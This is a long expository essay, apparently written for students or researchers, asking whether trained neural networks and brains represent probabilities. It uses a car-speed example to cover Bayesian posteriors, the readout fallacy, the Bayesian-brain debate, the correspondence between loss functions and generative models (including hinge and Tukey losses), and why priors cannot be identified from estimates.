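# Do trained networks represent probabilities? Loss functions, generative models and what could be tested

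## What does it mean to say that a trained network represents probabilities?

An artificial neural network is a program whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to reduce the loss function, which measures how bad an output is. Engineers train networks to recognise images, predict text and estimate physical quantities from noisy sensor readings, and neuroscientists use the trained networks as models of the brain. People in both fields often say that the trained network, or the brain, represents probabilities. That phrase can mean several different claims, some far easier to establish than others.

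### A car on the road

One example, from *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer* (Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues, 2024), is a network that estimates the speed of an approaching car. Its inputs are a speed reading from a camera and some indication of how clear the air is. The training data pair many past readings with the cars' true speeds, and the loss is the squared error, which is the square of the difference between the output and the true speed.

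Probability theory gives a standard against which to judge the output. The calculation starts from a generative model, a joint probability distribution over hidden causes and the observations they produce. Here the hidden cause is the true speed z and the observation is the reading x. The model has two parts. The prior, p(z), is the probability of each speed before any reading comes in; suppose that speeds on this road follow a bell curve centred on 20 mph with a standard deviation of 5. The likelihood, p(x|z), is the probability of a reading given the true speed; suppose that readings scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 5 mph on a clear day and 10 mph in fog. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the product so that the probabilities sum to one:

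p(z|x) = p(x|z) p(z) / p(x)

The result is the posterior, the probability of each speed after the reading.

With these numbers, a reading of 30 mph on a clear day gives a posterior centred on 25 mph, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 mph. In fog, the same reading gives a posterior centred on 22 mph, with a larger standard deviation of about 4.5 mph, because a noisier reading should get less weight. The centre is a/(1+a) times 20 mph plus 1/(1+a) times the reading, where a is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the prior (1 on the clear day, 4 in fog).

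A posterior is a distribution, but the speed network has to output one number. Two common summaries are the MAP (maximum a posteriori) estimate, which is the most probable value, and the posterior mean, which is the average of all possible values weighted by their probabilities. They are equal for a bell curve but can differ for other posteriors. If the posterior puts 60% on a speed of 20 mph and 40% on 40 mph, the MAP estimate is 20 mph and the mean is 28 mph, a speed with zero probability. The mean has the smallest expected squared error of any single output, so a flexible enough network trained on squared error with enough data will come close to it.

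This doesn't require us to describe the network in probabilistic terms. As Lippl and colleagues point out, a person who had never heard of likelihoods or normal distributions could get the same numbers by moving each reading towards the usual speed on the road, and moving it further when visibility is bad.

### Three claims

A researcher may mean that the network's output equals a posterior probability, or a summary of the posterior such as its mean. We call this the output claim. Suppose the network's task is now to output a number between 0 and 1 for whether the car is breaking a 20 mph limit. For a reading of 30 mph, the posterior probability is about 0.92 on the clear day and 0.67 in fog, and the claim is true if the network outputs those figures. We can check this by comparing the numbers, but only after specifying what the output is supposed to be the probability of. *A Spiking Neural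 Model of the Mental Lexicon* (2026), which describes a simulation of how neurons might store and retrieve words, notes about its own results that reading an activity of 0.8 as an 80% probability that a speaker intends a certain word adds an assumption about what the activity means. It also separates the chance that a system selects a word from the probability that the word produced the input. Similarly, a car that brakes on eight foggy mornings out of ten has a braking probability of 0.8, but this is not a posterior probability about any car's speed.

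The information claim is that the activity inside the network contains enough information to compute a posterior, whatever the network outputs. A reading of 30 mph on a clear day and a reading of 45 mph in fog both lead to an estimate of 25 mph, but the posterior is wider in the fog, so the estimate alone isn't enough to recover the width. The layers between input and output (the hidden layers) may still carry that information. *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback* (2016) reports that hidden layers preserved much of the information about posterior width, even though training on mean squared error guaranteed, in the limit, only that the networks would reproduce posterior means.

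A further claim, the use claim, is that the system uses its internal activity as the rules of probability require. Suppose a pedestrian wants to cross in front of the car. Crossing is safe if the car is doing less than 30 mph, getting across earns 1 point and a near miss loses 10. Bayesian decision theory, as described in *Representations of uncertainty* (Koblinger, Fiser and Lengyel, 2021), prescribes two steps: compute the posterior, then choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility over all possible states of the world, weighted by the posterior. On the clear day, with the estimate at 25 mph, the probability of a speed above 30 is about 0.08 and crossing has an expected value of roughly +0.14, so the pedestrian should cross. In fog, with the same estimate, that probability is about 0.13 and the expected value falls to −0.45, so the pedestrian should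 wait.

However, choosing well is weak evidence for the use claim. The best action is a function of the observations, as Koblinger and colleagues note, and a system could compute that function directly without ever forming a posterior, for example by using a table of which readings are safe in which weather. Forming a posterior first makes the system more flexible. If the payoffs change because the pedestrian is now pushing a pram, the part that estimates the speed can stay as it is and only the choice of action needs adjusting, whereas someone would have to rewrite the table. A posterior also makes it easier to combine the camera with a second source, such as the sound of the engine, because it already records how strong the camera's evidence is.

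### Why the information claim is cheap

The posterior is a function of the input. Anyone who has the raw reading, the state of the weather and a generative model can compute it with Bayes' rule. So any activity from which the input could be reconstructed also contains enough information to compute the posterior, even if that activity has undergone no processing. The same is true of the pixels of a photograph. Haefner, Savin and colleagues (2024) concede at the outset of *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* that probabilistic information is already present at the retina.

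In *When sufficiency is insufficient*, Kalburge and Lengyel (2025) describe a mistake they call the readout fallacy. A researcher trains a separate decoder, or probe, on a network's hidden layer, finds that the probe can output the correct posterior, and concludes that the network computed it. But a powerful enough probe can do the whole inference itself. Their example is a "copycat" network, which only passes its inputs along. Its hidden layer is sufficient for the posterior in the technical sense, meaning that it keeps all the information the input contains about the posterior, and a larger network could build on that layer as successfully as on one that encoded a distribution.

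Lippl and colleagues draw a parallel with object recognition. One could in principle decode from the retina whether a person is looking at a face or a house, since all the information that later visual areas use passes through it. But few would say that the retina represents faces, because the decoder would have to perform most of the visual system's computation itself.

The information claim is easy to satisfy, so confirming it proves little, but it can fail, and a failure would be informative. If no probe, however powerful, could tell the clear-day 25 from the foggy 25, the layer would have lost the width of the posterior, and no later stage could recover it from that layer.

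### Pan-probabilism and a working definition

The reasoning about the retina implies that every representation is probabilistic, a result Lippl and colleagues call pan-probabilism. They imagine a single neuron that fires in proportion to the speed of a car. A downstream observer could treat the firing rate as evidence, add assumptions about the neuron's noise and a prior over speeds, and derive a full distribution over speeds, even though the neuron seems to encode only one number. Since the same procedure works for any representation, "probabilistic representation" comes to mean no more than "representation".

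Most experimenters take a middle course, usually without saying so, and count a representation as probabilistic because of its role in computation. Requiring the system to represent the axioms and formal tools of probability theory would exclude nearly everything of interest. A statistician at work might meet that requirement, but a monkey judging the motion of dots would not, and neither would a statistician crossing the road.

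In Haefner and colleagues' version of this view, a pattern of activity represents a probability distribution if there is a mapping from activity to distributions, and if the computations that follow are consistent with both that mapping and the rules of probability. The retina and the copycat network easily meet the first condition, so the second has to separate systems that represent probabilities from those that don't. The definition therefore requires the use claim.

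It yields nothing testable until someone fills in the details, which Haefner and colleagues arrange as four questions:

- Which variable are the probabilities about?
- Which generative model are they based on?
- Which features of the activity carry them?
- Which aspect of the posterior do those features capture?

Whether evidence supports the claim that a network represents probabilities can depend on which variable the probabilities are about. Neurons in the primary visual cortex respond most strongly to edges of a particular orientation. According to one hypothesis, neural activity consists of random samples from a posterior distribution, so greater certainty should reduce the spread of the samples. If the posterior is over orientation, raising the contrast of the image should narrow the range of orientations to which a neuron responds. Recordings show approximately no narrowing, which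 seems to count against the hypothesis. But if the posterior is over the intensity of small patches of the image, the same hypothesis predicts that higher contrast will scale up a neuron's responses and leave the shape of its response curve roughly unchanged, which matches the recordings.

The generative model here is the system's own, and it may be wrong. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (Walker, Pohl and colleagues, 2022) stresses that uncertainty, unlike speed, belongs to an observer's beliefs and depends on the model the observer assumes. Two drivers, one used to city streets and the other to country roads, can take the same reading of 30 mph, apply Bayes' rule correctly and arrive at different posteriors.

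In a brain, the candidates for this activity include firing rates, the timing of individual spikes and membrane voltages. In an artificial network, they would be the values in a particular layer or group of units. The activity might encode parameters of the posterior, such as its mean and variance, or samples drawn from it. A point estimate does not meet Haefner and colleagues' definition. A speed network that carried only the figure 25 would fail it even though 25 is exactly the posterior mean, so the output claim can be true where the use claim is false.

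They acknowledge a weakness in this definition. When a system's inferences deviate from Bayes' rule under one generative model, a researcher can often alter the model until the deviation disappears. Consistency with the rules of probability is therefore a real constraint only if the researcher fixes the model before looking at the data. Their paper also assumes that some population of sensory neurons carries probabilistic beliefs, and compares the codes it might use. That is a reasonable way to organise a research programme, but it gives a sceptic no reason to accept the assumption.

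### Where the dispute came from

Claims that a system represents probabilities, such as the Bayesian account of perception, had sceptics before modern deep learning. Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist, held that perception is a best guess about the world, based on present sensation and past experience. The Bayesian account puts that idea into equations, and perceived speed is one of its leading examples. Low-contrast patterns usually appear to move more slowly than high-contrast ones. Stocker and Simoncelli (2006), in *Noise characteristics and prior expectations in human visual speed perception*, explain this illusion with a prior that favours low speeds. Low contrast makes the measurement noisier and the likelihood broader, so the prior pulls the estimate further down. They asked five people to judge which of two drifting patterns moved faster, and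 inferred each person's prior and noise from the answers. The fitted model had 18 free parameters and described the choices nearly as well as a set of separate curves with 144 parameters.

In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), Bowers and Davis used speed perception as their first example in a critique of Bayesian modelling. They observed that the slow-speed prior came from the illusion it was meant to explain, and that Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson had earlier acknowledged having no direct evidence for it. Other experimenters then found that fast patterns can look faster at low contrast. Stocker and Simoncelli had already suggested that a prior that rises again at high speeds would fit such data too. Bowers and Davis concluded that because priors, likelihoods and payoffs can all be adjusted after the fact, Bayesian models can make almost any behaviour look optimal.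 Jones and Love had made a similar criticism in 2011.

Bayesian researchers replied to both critiques. In *The imaginary fundamentalists*, Chater, Goodman and colleagues told Jones and Love that the field they attacked did not exist, and that actual Bayesian work compares rival models and addresses algorithms and neural circuits. In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) objected that Bowers and Davis had misdescribed how researchers use the models and had not weighed the framework against specific alternatives. These replies have some merit, since a model with 18 parameters can fail to fit 72 experimental conditions, and simpler Bayesian models of the same data did fit much worse. But a good fit shows only that one Bayesian description works, which doesn't address the critics' worry that some Bayesian description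 would always fit.

Mangalam (2025), in *The myth of the Bayesian brain*, repeats the complaint in much the same terms. Xue and Rahnev (2026), in *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition*, blame the stalemate partly on confusing the problem the mind solves with the procedure it follows, and propose to test only whether the procedure applies Bayes' rule explicitly. They report that, for judgements of confidence in what one has seen, models that don't apply Bayes' rule have so far fitted better. Their criterion is narrower than that of Haefner and colleagues because it excludes some models that work by sampling, so a brain or network could pass one test and fail the other.

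Lippl and colleagues give two separate reasons why it is difficult to conclude from the evidence that a network represents probabilities. The first, model indeterminacy, is that a computation can be read as probabilistic inference if the generative model is chosen to fit. The second, representational indeterminacy, is that a representation of uncertainty about the car's speed is hard to tell from a representation of the fog that causes that uncertainty.

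## Does every loss function correspond to a generative model?

Model indeterminacy depends on algebra that turns a loss into a probability. Lippl and colleagues use it to argue that minimising almost any loss amounts to maximising a posterior probability under some generative model. *Probabilistic deep learning*, a set of Cambridge lecture notes, suggests that "any sane loss function" arguably has a matching probability model. The algebra works for the most common losses but fails for some others.

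### From a loss to a probability

Write y for the correct answer in a training example (here, the car's true speed), f for the network's prediction, and l(y, f) for the loss. The construction makes an answer more probable the smaller its loss. It takes the exponential of minus the loss and divides by the total over all possible answers:

p(y | f) = exp(−l(y, f)) / Z, where Z = ∫ exp(−l(y, f)) dy

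Dividing by Z, the normalising constant, makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking the negative logarithm gives −log p(y | f) = l(y, f) + log Z. So if Z is the same for every prediction, the prediction with the lowest loss also makes the correct answer most probable.

The losses on individual training examples add up, whereas the probabilities of independent events multiply. The exponential turns sums into products, which Jewson and Rossell (2021), in *General Bayesian Loss Function Selection and the use of Improper Models*, give as a reason for choosing it over other decreasing functions. The network with the smallest total loss is then the one that makes the whole set of correct answers most probable. Statisticians call this the maximum likelihood solution.

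Half the squared error, (y − f)²/2, gives a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) centred on the prediction, with a standard deviation of 1 and Z = √(2π). The absolute error, |y − f|, gives a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails, with Z = 2. At an error of 10 mph, the density is e⁻⁵⁰ times its peak value under the Gaussian and e⁻¹⁰ times under the Laplace. This is why a few wild readings distort a network trained on squared error more than one trained on absolute error.

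Classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy. The network computes a score for each label, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total. The loss is minus the logarithm of the number for the correct label. If the network outputs 0.9 for "speeding" and 0.1 for "not speeding", the loss is 0.11 when the car is speeding and 2.30 when it is not. The exponentials of minus those losses are 0.9 and 0.1 again. Softmax outputs always sum to one, so Z is 1 for every prediction. The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) shows why by splitting cross-entropy into an energy, which is low when the correct label's score is high, and the logarithm of the softmax total, which is the log Z for that energy.

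### Penalties as priors

Engineers often add a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. An L2 penalty adds λw² for each weight w, and an L1 penalty adds λ|w|, where λ sets the strength. The same construction turns the L2 penalty into a Gaussian prior with variance 1/(2λ) and the L1 penalty into a Laplace prior. Since Bayes' rule multiplies prior and likelihood, the loss plus the penalty equals the negative log-posterior over the weights, up to a constant, and the trained weights are a MAP estimate. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) derives this result after assuming that the network's output sets the parameters of an exponential family, a class of distributions that includes the Gaussian and the categorical. These distributions include a normalising term, so the assumption rules out the difficulties described below.

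This is a posterior over weights given the training data, but the same algebra applies to a single estimate, such as a car's speed given a reading. On the clear day, the speed z that minimises (30 − z)²/50 + (z − 20)²/50 is 25 mph. In fog the first term becomes (30 − z)²/200, and the minimum moves to 22 mph. These are the posterior means from the earlier example. The answer is the same whether we call the second term a prior over speeds or a penalty on unusual estimates.

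The equivalence holds only for the MAP estimate, not for the rest of the posterior. Engineers like the L1 penalty because it sets many weights to exactly zero. Under a Laplace prior, the most probable set of weights contains those zeros, but the posterior gives zero probability to any weight being exactly zero. Shahbaba, Yu and van Dyk (2011), in *Comment on Article by Polson and Scott*, observe that the Bayesian version of the lasso (linear regression with an L1 penalty) therefore loses the sparsity that made the lasso popular.

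### Losses with an infinite total

Lippl and colleagues require Z to be finite for p(y | f) to be well defined, and say that every loss growing faster than the logarithm meets this condition. The loss log(1 + |u|), where u is the error y − f, does not. The exponential of minus this loss is 1/(1 + |u|), which shrinks so slowly that Z, the area under the curve, is infinite, so dividing by Z does not give a distribution.

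Doubling the loss fixes this failure. It does not change which network has the smallest loss, and it gives 1/(1 + |u|)², which has a finite area of 2. Any multiple above 1 would also work. So log(1 + |u|) does have a generative model, a distribution with very heavy tails, although the construction does not produce it at the original scale.

No such fix exists for losses with a ceiling. Statisticians use these to limit the influence of outliers, and Jewson and Rossell take Tukey's loss as their main example. It behaves like squared error for small errors and becomes flat beyond a cut-off. With a common cut-off of about 4.7 standard deviations, the loss never rises more than 3.66 above its minimum, so the curve never falls below 2.6% of its peak and the area under it is infinite. Multiplying the loss by any positive number leaves the area infinite. Doubling it, for example, only lowers the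 floor to 0.07%.

Jewson and Rossell call the result an improper model and interpret it as describing relative probabilities. With that cut-off, an answer equal to the prediction is about 39 times as likely as an answer near any one point beyond the cut-off. To compare an improper model with an ordinary one, they check how well the slope of each curve's logarithm matches the data. Z is a constant, so it doesn't affect the slope, and the comparison works even when Z is infinite. This gives a principled way to choose between Tukey's loss and squared error for a given data set. However, an improper model cannot produce simulated speeds or give the probability that the error is below 5 mph, so it isn't a generative model in the sense used here.

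When the answer comes from a finite list of labels, Z is a sum of finitely many terms, so it cannot be infinite. A classifier's loss can still fail to correspond to a generative model for another reason.

### Totals that change with the prediction

A finite Z guarantees that p(y | f) exists, but not that minimising the loss maximises the likelihood. The negative log-likelihood, −log p(y | f), is the loss plus log Z, so if Z varies with f, training on the loss alone leaves out a term that affects which prediction is best.

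Losses that depend only on the error avoid this problem when the answer can be any real number, because changing the prediction slides the curve along the line but leaves the area under it the same. Car speeds don't meet this condition, since they cannot be negative. If we cut the curve off at zero, the area for a prediction of 0 mph is half the area for a prediction of 50 mph. We can either accept a model that gives some probability to negative speeds or give up exact equivalence. For predictions around 25 mph, the difference is tiny.

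The missing term matters a great deal if the network also outputs a standard deviation s, so that it can report more uncertainty in fog. The negative logarithm of a Gaussian is then (y − f)²/(2s²) + log s, plus a constant. Without log s, training could bring the loss close to zero for any prediction by making s very large. *Probabilistic deep learning* uses input-dependent noise as an example of a model that is easy to derive from probabilities but hard to reach by thinking only about prediction losses.

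A loss function can correspond to a generative model for one kind of data but not for another. Variational autoencoders are networks that compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it, and many of them use the two-label form of cross-entropy, −y log f − (1 − y) log(1 − f), for each pixel. That is correct if every pixel is black (0) or white (1). If brightness can take any value in between, the normalising constant Z becomes an integral that varies with f. It is 0.5 at f = 0.5, 0.36 at f = 0.9 and 0.21 at f = 0.99. *The continuous Bernoulli* (2019) calls the use of this loss on grey pixels a pervasive error in highly cited papers and software tutorials. Restoring Z improved the usual lower bound on the data's log-probability by about 300 nats (units of natural logarithm) and made the generated images look better. The correction also changes what the network learns. For a pixel whose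 average brightness is 0.67, the uncorrected loss is smallest at f = 0.67 and the corrected loss at f = 0.9.

The hinge loss is the best-known case among classifiers. Let y be +1 for a speeding car and −1 for any other car, and let the network output a score f whose sign is the predicted label. The loss is max(0, 1 − yf), which is zero when f has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1. The exponentials of minus the loss are as follows:

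| Score f | Label +1 | Label −1 | Total Z | Label +1 after dividing by Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 1.14 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

The last column contains valid probabilities, but maximising them can produce a different network from minimising the hinge loss. For a speeding car, the hinge loss is zero at scores of both 1 and 2, so minimising it does not push the score above 1. The negative logarithm of the normalised probability falls from 0.13 to 0.05 between those scores, so maximum likelihood would keep raising the score.

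### Repairs for the hinge loss

The hinge loss comes from support vector machines, which separate two classes with as wide a margin as possible by minimising this loss plus an L2 penalty. A probabilistic reading would be useful because an ordinary support vector machine outputs a label without a probability.

Sollich overlooked the normalisation problem in a first attempt, then set out to solve it in *Bayesian Methods for Support Vector Machines* (2002). Dividing by Z would not work, because the support vector machine would no longer be the MAP solution. Sollich instead normalises the joint distribution over scoring functions and data sets as a whole. The first step is to scale down all the exponentials by the same factor so that no total exceeds 1. With the numbers above, the totals at scores of 0, 1 and 2 become 0.65, 1 and 0.92.

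An imaginary sampling procedure then generates the data. It draws a scoring function from a Gaussian prior, then repeatedly draws an input and assigns it one of the two labels, each with its shrunken probability. The two probabilities can sum to less than one, and the shortfall is 35% at a score of 0 and 8% at a score of 2. With that leftover probability, the procedure discards everything and restarts with a new scoring function. It continues until it has generated a full data set without a restart. The resulting model is a proper joint distribution, and its MAP solution is exactly the standard support vector machine.

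The repair adds assumptions that did not seem to be part of the hinge loss. Inputs with scores between −1 and 1 must be rarer than they would otherwise be, because examples there are more likely to trigger a restart. The prior over scoring functions also depends on the size of the data set. A function that gave every input a score of 0 would get through ten examples without a restart only about 1% of the time, and a thousand examples practically never. It's hard to read a prior as a belief about the world if it changes with the number of examples someone plans to collect. Sollich accepts this dependence and points out that another method, the relevance vector machine, has a prior that depends even on where the training inputs lie.

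Support vector machines for regression do not need this repair. Their loss depends only on the size of the error, so Z does not depend on the prediction. The loss is zero for errors smaller than some tolerance and grows in proportion to the excess beyond it.

Polson and Scott (2011), in *Data Augmentation for Support Vector Machines*, leave the exponentials unnormalised and call their product a pseudo-likelihood. They note that one could in principle divide by the total, but they don't, because the unnormalised version gives the traditional estimator. Their main result rewrites each example's term as a mixture of bell curves:

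exp(−2 max(u, 0)) = ∫ (1/√(2πλ)) exp(−(u + λ)²/(2λ)) dλ

Here u is 1 − yf, and λ is an extra hidden variable for each example, ranging from zero to infinity. Once the values of λ are fixed, fitting the classifier is a weighted least-squares problem. An algorithm can alternate between updating λ and refitting the classifier, or draw random samples of the coefficients.

Polson and Scott say that their joint density does not integrate to one, so although the variable λ looks like a hidden cause in a generative model, it only gives them a way of computing. *Permuted and Augmented Stick-Breaking Bayesian Multinomial Regression* (2016) notes that support vector machines still predict labels, not class probabilities, under this method. Shahbaba and colleagues question whether mathematical equivalence is worth pursuing, since one could instead choose a Bayesian model with the desired properties,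 such as a Gaussian process classifier. Later work can obscure the fact that the density is unnormalised. *Data Augmentation for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2019), for example, applies the formula to deep networks and calls the unnormalised term a likelihood.

### The scale of a loss

Multiplying a loss by a positive number, or adding a term that depends only on the correct answer, leaves the best prediction unchanged, as the lecture notes *Evaluation* explain. If there is a penalty on the weights, we have to multiply it by the same number. This freedom let us match log(1 + |u|) to a generative model, but it also makes it harder to infer uncertainty from a loss.

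The loss c(y − f)² corresponds to a Gaussian with variance 1/(2c), so the variance is 1 when c = 0.5 and 0.25 when c = 2. Two engineers could train networks with these two values of c and end up with identical weights, activity and outputs. The construction would still attribute a standard deviation of 1 mph to the first network and 0.5 mph to the second.

In the earlier example, the variance of the true speed given a reading is 12.5 on the clear day and 20 in fog, which requires c = 0.04 and c = 0.025 respectively. An ordinary squared-error loss has the same c in all weather, so the model derived from it must be wrong about the uncertainty on some days, even if every prediction is exactly the posterior mean.

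One can estimate the noise level separately, from the errors that remain after training. *Probabilistic deep learning* does this for a fixed noise level and notes that the step cannot be interpreted as minimising a prediction loss. *Probabilistic Methods for Support Vector Machines* (Sollich, 1999) describes a similar difficulty, that the MAP solution does not unambiguously determine a support vector machine's noise level. Sollich instead chooses the value that makes the training data most probable after averaging over all scoring functions.

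Doubling cross-entropy, by contrast, squares the probabilities, which then sum to 0.5 for an even split between two labels but to 0.82 for a split of 0.9 and 0.1. Z now depends on the prediction, so the loss corresponds to a generative model only at its original scale. Cross-entropy therefore specifies definite probabilities, while squared error specifies the centre of a distribution but not its width. Whether the cross-entropy probabilities are correct depends on the data and on how well training succeeds.

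### Beliefs about parameters without a model of the data

A loss can also produce a probability distribution over parameters directly, with no distribution over the data. Suppose a town wants to know the median speed θ on a road. The sum of |θ − x| over the observed speeds x is smallest at the sample median, whatever the distribution of speeds looks like. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, show how to get from such a loss to a full set of beliefs about θ, starting from a prior π(θ):

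π(θ | x) ∝ exp(−w l(θ, x)) π(θ)

The number w sets how much the data count relative to the prior. The formula looks like Bayes' rule with the exponential in place of the likelihood, and it reduces to Bayes' rule if w is 1 and the loss is a negative log-likelihood.

Their justification comes from decision theory. A good set of beliefs about θ should give a low expected loss on the data and stay close to the prior, so they minimise the sum of the expected loss and a measure of distance from the prior. They also require coherence, meaning that updating on two observations together must give the same result as updating on one and then the other. They prove that only the Kullback–Leibler divergence meets this requirement, and the formula above gives the distribution that minimises the resulting sum.

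A loss-based posterior requires a finite total over values of θ, not over possible observations, which is a much weaker condition. If the loss is never negative, exp(−loss) is at most 1, so any prior that integrates to one guarantees a finite total. Tukey's loss and the hinge loss both meet this condition. A network trained on either can therefore have a valid loss-based posterior over its weights, even though neither loss yields a distribution over answers.

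However, the spread of this posterior depends on w. Setting w to zero leaves the prior unchanged, and a very large w concentrates all belief on the value with the smallest loss. Bissiri and colleagues offer several ways to choose w, one of which makes the expected loss from the data match the expected loss from the prior. For squared error with a Gaussian prior, this gives w = 1/(2σ²), the same value that a Gaussian model of the data would give. But σ² is the variance of the observations, so choosing w this way still requires information about how the data scatter.

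A distribution over parameters is different from a model of the data. *Probabilistic deep learning* compares 3 heads in 4 coin tosses with 3 million heads in 4 million. The fitted model of the data gives heads a probability of 0.75 on the next toss in both cases, but we should be far more confident of that figure in the second, and a distribution over the parameter expresses that confidence. Similarly, the town might know the median speed to within half a mile per hour and have no idea how likely the next car is to exceed 30.

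### A precise version of the claim

A loss l(y, f) corresponds to a generative model of the answers if there is a positive multiple c, and a non-negative weight h(y) for each possible answer, such that

∫ h(y) exp(−c l(y, f)) dy

is finite, greater than zero, and the same for every prediction f that the network can make. (For labels, a sum replaces the integral.) The weight h(y) allows for added terms that depend only on the answer. When the condition holds, minimising the loss is exactly maximum likelihood.

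Squared error and absolute error satisfy this condition when the answer can be any real number. So does every other non-negative loss that depends only on the error and grows at least as fast as some multiple of the logarithm of the error's size. This requirement is slightly weaker than the one Lippl and colleagues give. Cross-entropy satisfies the condition with c = 1. The hinge loss does not satisfy it for any c and h. For scores above 1, the total is h(+1) + h(−1) exp(−c(1 + f)), which changes with f unless h(−1) is zero, and scores below −1 require h(+1) to be zero as well. Tukey's loss also fails for every c and h if predictions can be any real number.

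A looser version of the claim covers these cases too. We can start with any finite, non-negative loss, any proper prior over the weights, and any proper distribution h(y) over answers, then multiply the prior by h(y) exp(−l(y, f)) for every training example. Each exponential is at most 1, so the total over all weights and all possible sets of answers is at most 1, and dividing by this total gives a joint distribution. Its posterior over the weights is proportional to the original prior times the exponential of minus the total loss, so the MAP estimate is the network that minimises the loss plus the penalty. This is a more general form of Sollich's repair, and it has the same oddity. The joint distribution's prior over weights differs from the original and depends on the loss, the number of training examples and their inputs. Nearly every loss therefore has a generative model of this kind,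 but the model can't be written down without first knowing the loss.

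## Can outputs and choices single out one generative model and one goal?

We can nearly always construct a generative model that corresponds to a given loss. Experimenters usually face the opposite problem of inferring the prior, likelihood and goal behind a system's outputs or choices.

### What estimates leave open

Suppose two observers both assume that speeds on a road follow a bell curve centred on 20 mph. One assumes that the prior and noise variances are both 4, and the other assumes that both are 100. For any reading, both estimate a speed halfway between 20 mph and the reading, so they both estimate 25 mph when the reading is 30 mph. But their posterior variances are 2 and 50, so the first gives a 0.02% probability that the car is going faster than 30 mph, and the second gives 24%. With the payoffs from the earlier street-crossing example, the first should cross and the second should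 wait.

When the noise is Gaussian and the estimate is the posterior mean, estimates and uncertainty are linked by an identity that Liu (2026), in *Can one regularizer reproduce posterior means at two noise levels?*, uses to limit how fast an estimate can change:

posterior variance = noise variance × slope of the estimate

The slope is how far the estimate moves when the reading rises by 1 mph. It is ½ for both observers, so multiplying their noise variances by the slope gives 4 × ½ = 2 and 100 × ½ = 50. We can work out the slope from the estimates, but we need another source for the noise variance.

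Bell curves are not the only priors with this problem. Imagine a road where half the vehicles are tractors doing 10 mph and half are cars doing 30 mph, and where the noise variance is 100. The posterior mean is 20 + 10 tanh((x − 20)/10), an S-shaped function of the reading x. An observer who assumes half as much noise and a third group of vehicles doing 20 mph can produce exactly the same curve:

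| | Two-speed observer | Three-speed observer |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed noise variance | 100 | 50 |
| Prior for 10, 20 and 30 mph | 0.500, 0, 0.500 | 0.366, 0.269, 0.366 |
| Estimate for a reading of 30 mph | 27.6 mph | 27.6 mph |
| Posterior for 10, 20 and 30 mph | 0.119, 0, 0.881 | 0.014, 0.210, 0.776 |

In the three-speed example, changing the weather can tell the two observers apart if the rival must keep one prior for all weathers. If fog raises the true noise variance to 400 and the rival still assumes half of that, the two curves match only if the rival's prior for 20 mph rises from 27% to 44%. Changing the weather does not help when the prior and the noise are both bell curves. A prior variance of 25 with noise variances of 25 in clear air and 100 in fog gives the same estimates as a prior variance of 100 with noise variances of 100 and 400.

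If we know the noise variance, the ambiguity disappears. By Tweedie's formula, the posterior mean minus the reading equals the noise variance times the slope of log p(x), where p(x) is the density of readings. The whole curve of estimates therefore determines p(x), which is the prior blurred by the noise. Only one prior produces a given density when blurred by a known Gaussian, so the curve also determines the prior. In practice, small errors in the measured curve can become large errors in the prior. The argument also assumes that the estimates are posterior means.

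### Posterior means that look like MAP estimates

That last assumption is hard to check from the estimates themselves. In *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?*, Gribonval (2011) considered a signal with added Gaussian noise of a fixed variance, equally strong in every direction and uncorrelated. For any prior, the posterior mean is then also the value z that minimises

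½(x − z)² + φ(z)

for some penalty φ. This is the formula for a MAP estimate with Gaussian noise, with φ in the place of the negative log-prior. But the prior we would read off from φ is generally not the one that produced the posterior mean.

For a single quantity, we can derive the penalty φ from the posterior mean. At the minimum, the slope of φ must equal x − z, the gap between the reading and the estimate. The posterior mean always rises with the reading (unless the prior puts everything on one value), so each estimate comes from only one reading and has only one gap. Integrating this gap over the estimates gives φ.

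On the road with tractors and cars, a reading of 30 mph gives an estimate of 27.6 mph, so the penalty's slope at 27.6 is 2.4. A reading of 20 mph gives an estimate of 20 mph, so the slope there is zero and the penalty is at its lowest. No vehicle on this road travels at 20 mph, but someone who interpreted the penalty as a prior would conclude that 20 mph is the most common speed and that 10 and 30 mph are each about 82% as likely.

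Gribonval and Nikolova (2018), in *On Bayesian Estimation and Proximity Operators*, prove that for a single quantity with additive noise, under mild conditions, the result holds for every prior exactly when the noise distribution is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density never curves upwards. The Gaussian and Laplace distributions qualify, but distributions with very heavy tails do not. On the tractor road, if wild camera errors are common enough, a reading of 300 mph gives almost no information about the vehicle, and the posterior mean falls back towards 20 mph, whereas a penalised least-squares estimate can never fall as the reading rises. For several quantities, ordinary squared error works for every prior only if the additive noise is Gaussian, uncorrelated and equally strong in all directions. Gribonval and Machart (2013), in *Reconciling “priors” & “priors” without prejudice?*,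 extended the result to blurred signals and correlated Gaussian noise.

Not every penalized estimate is a posterior mean, so outputs can rule out some descriptions. An L1 penalty on the distance from 20 mph gives an estimate of exactly 20 mph for a range of readings and other estimates outside that range. Under Gaussian noise, a posterior mean cannot stay constant over a range of readings unless the prior puts all its probability on one speed, and then it never changes. So no prior makes these estimates posterior means, although they are MAP estimates under a Laplace prior.

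Gribonval and Nikolova object that researchers often infer from an L1 penalty that the engineer assumes a Laplace prior. Engineers usually just want the zeros the penalty produces, and signals drawn from a Laplace distribution are not sparse in that way. In some problems with few, nearly noiseless measurements of Laplace-distributed signals, the MAP estimate under the correct prior does worse than an estimate with a simple quadratic penalty.

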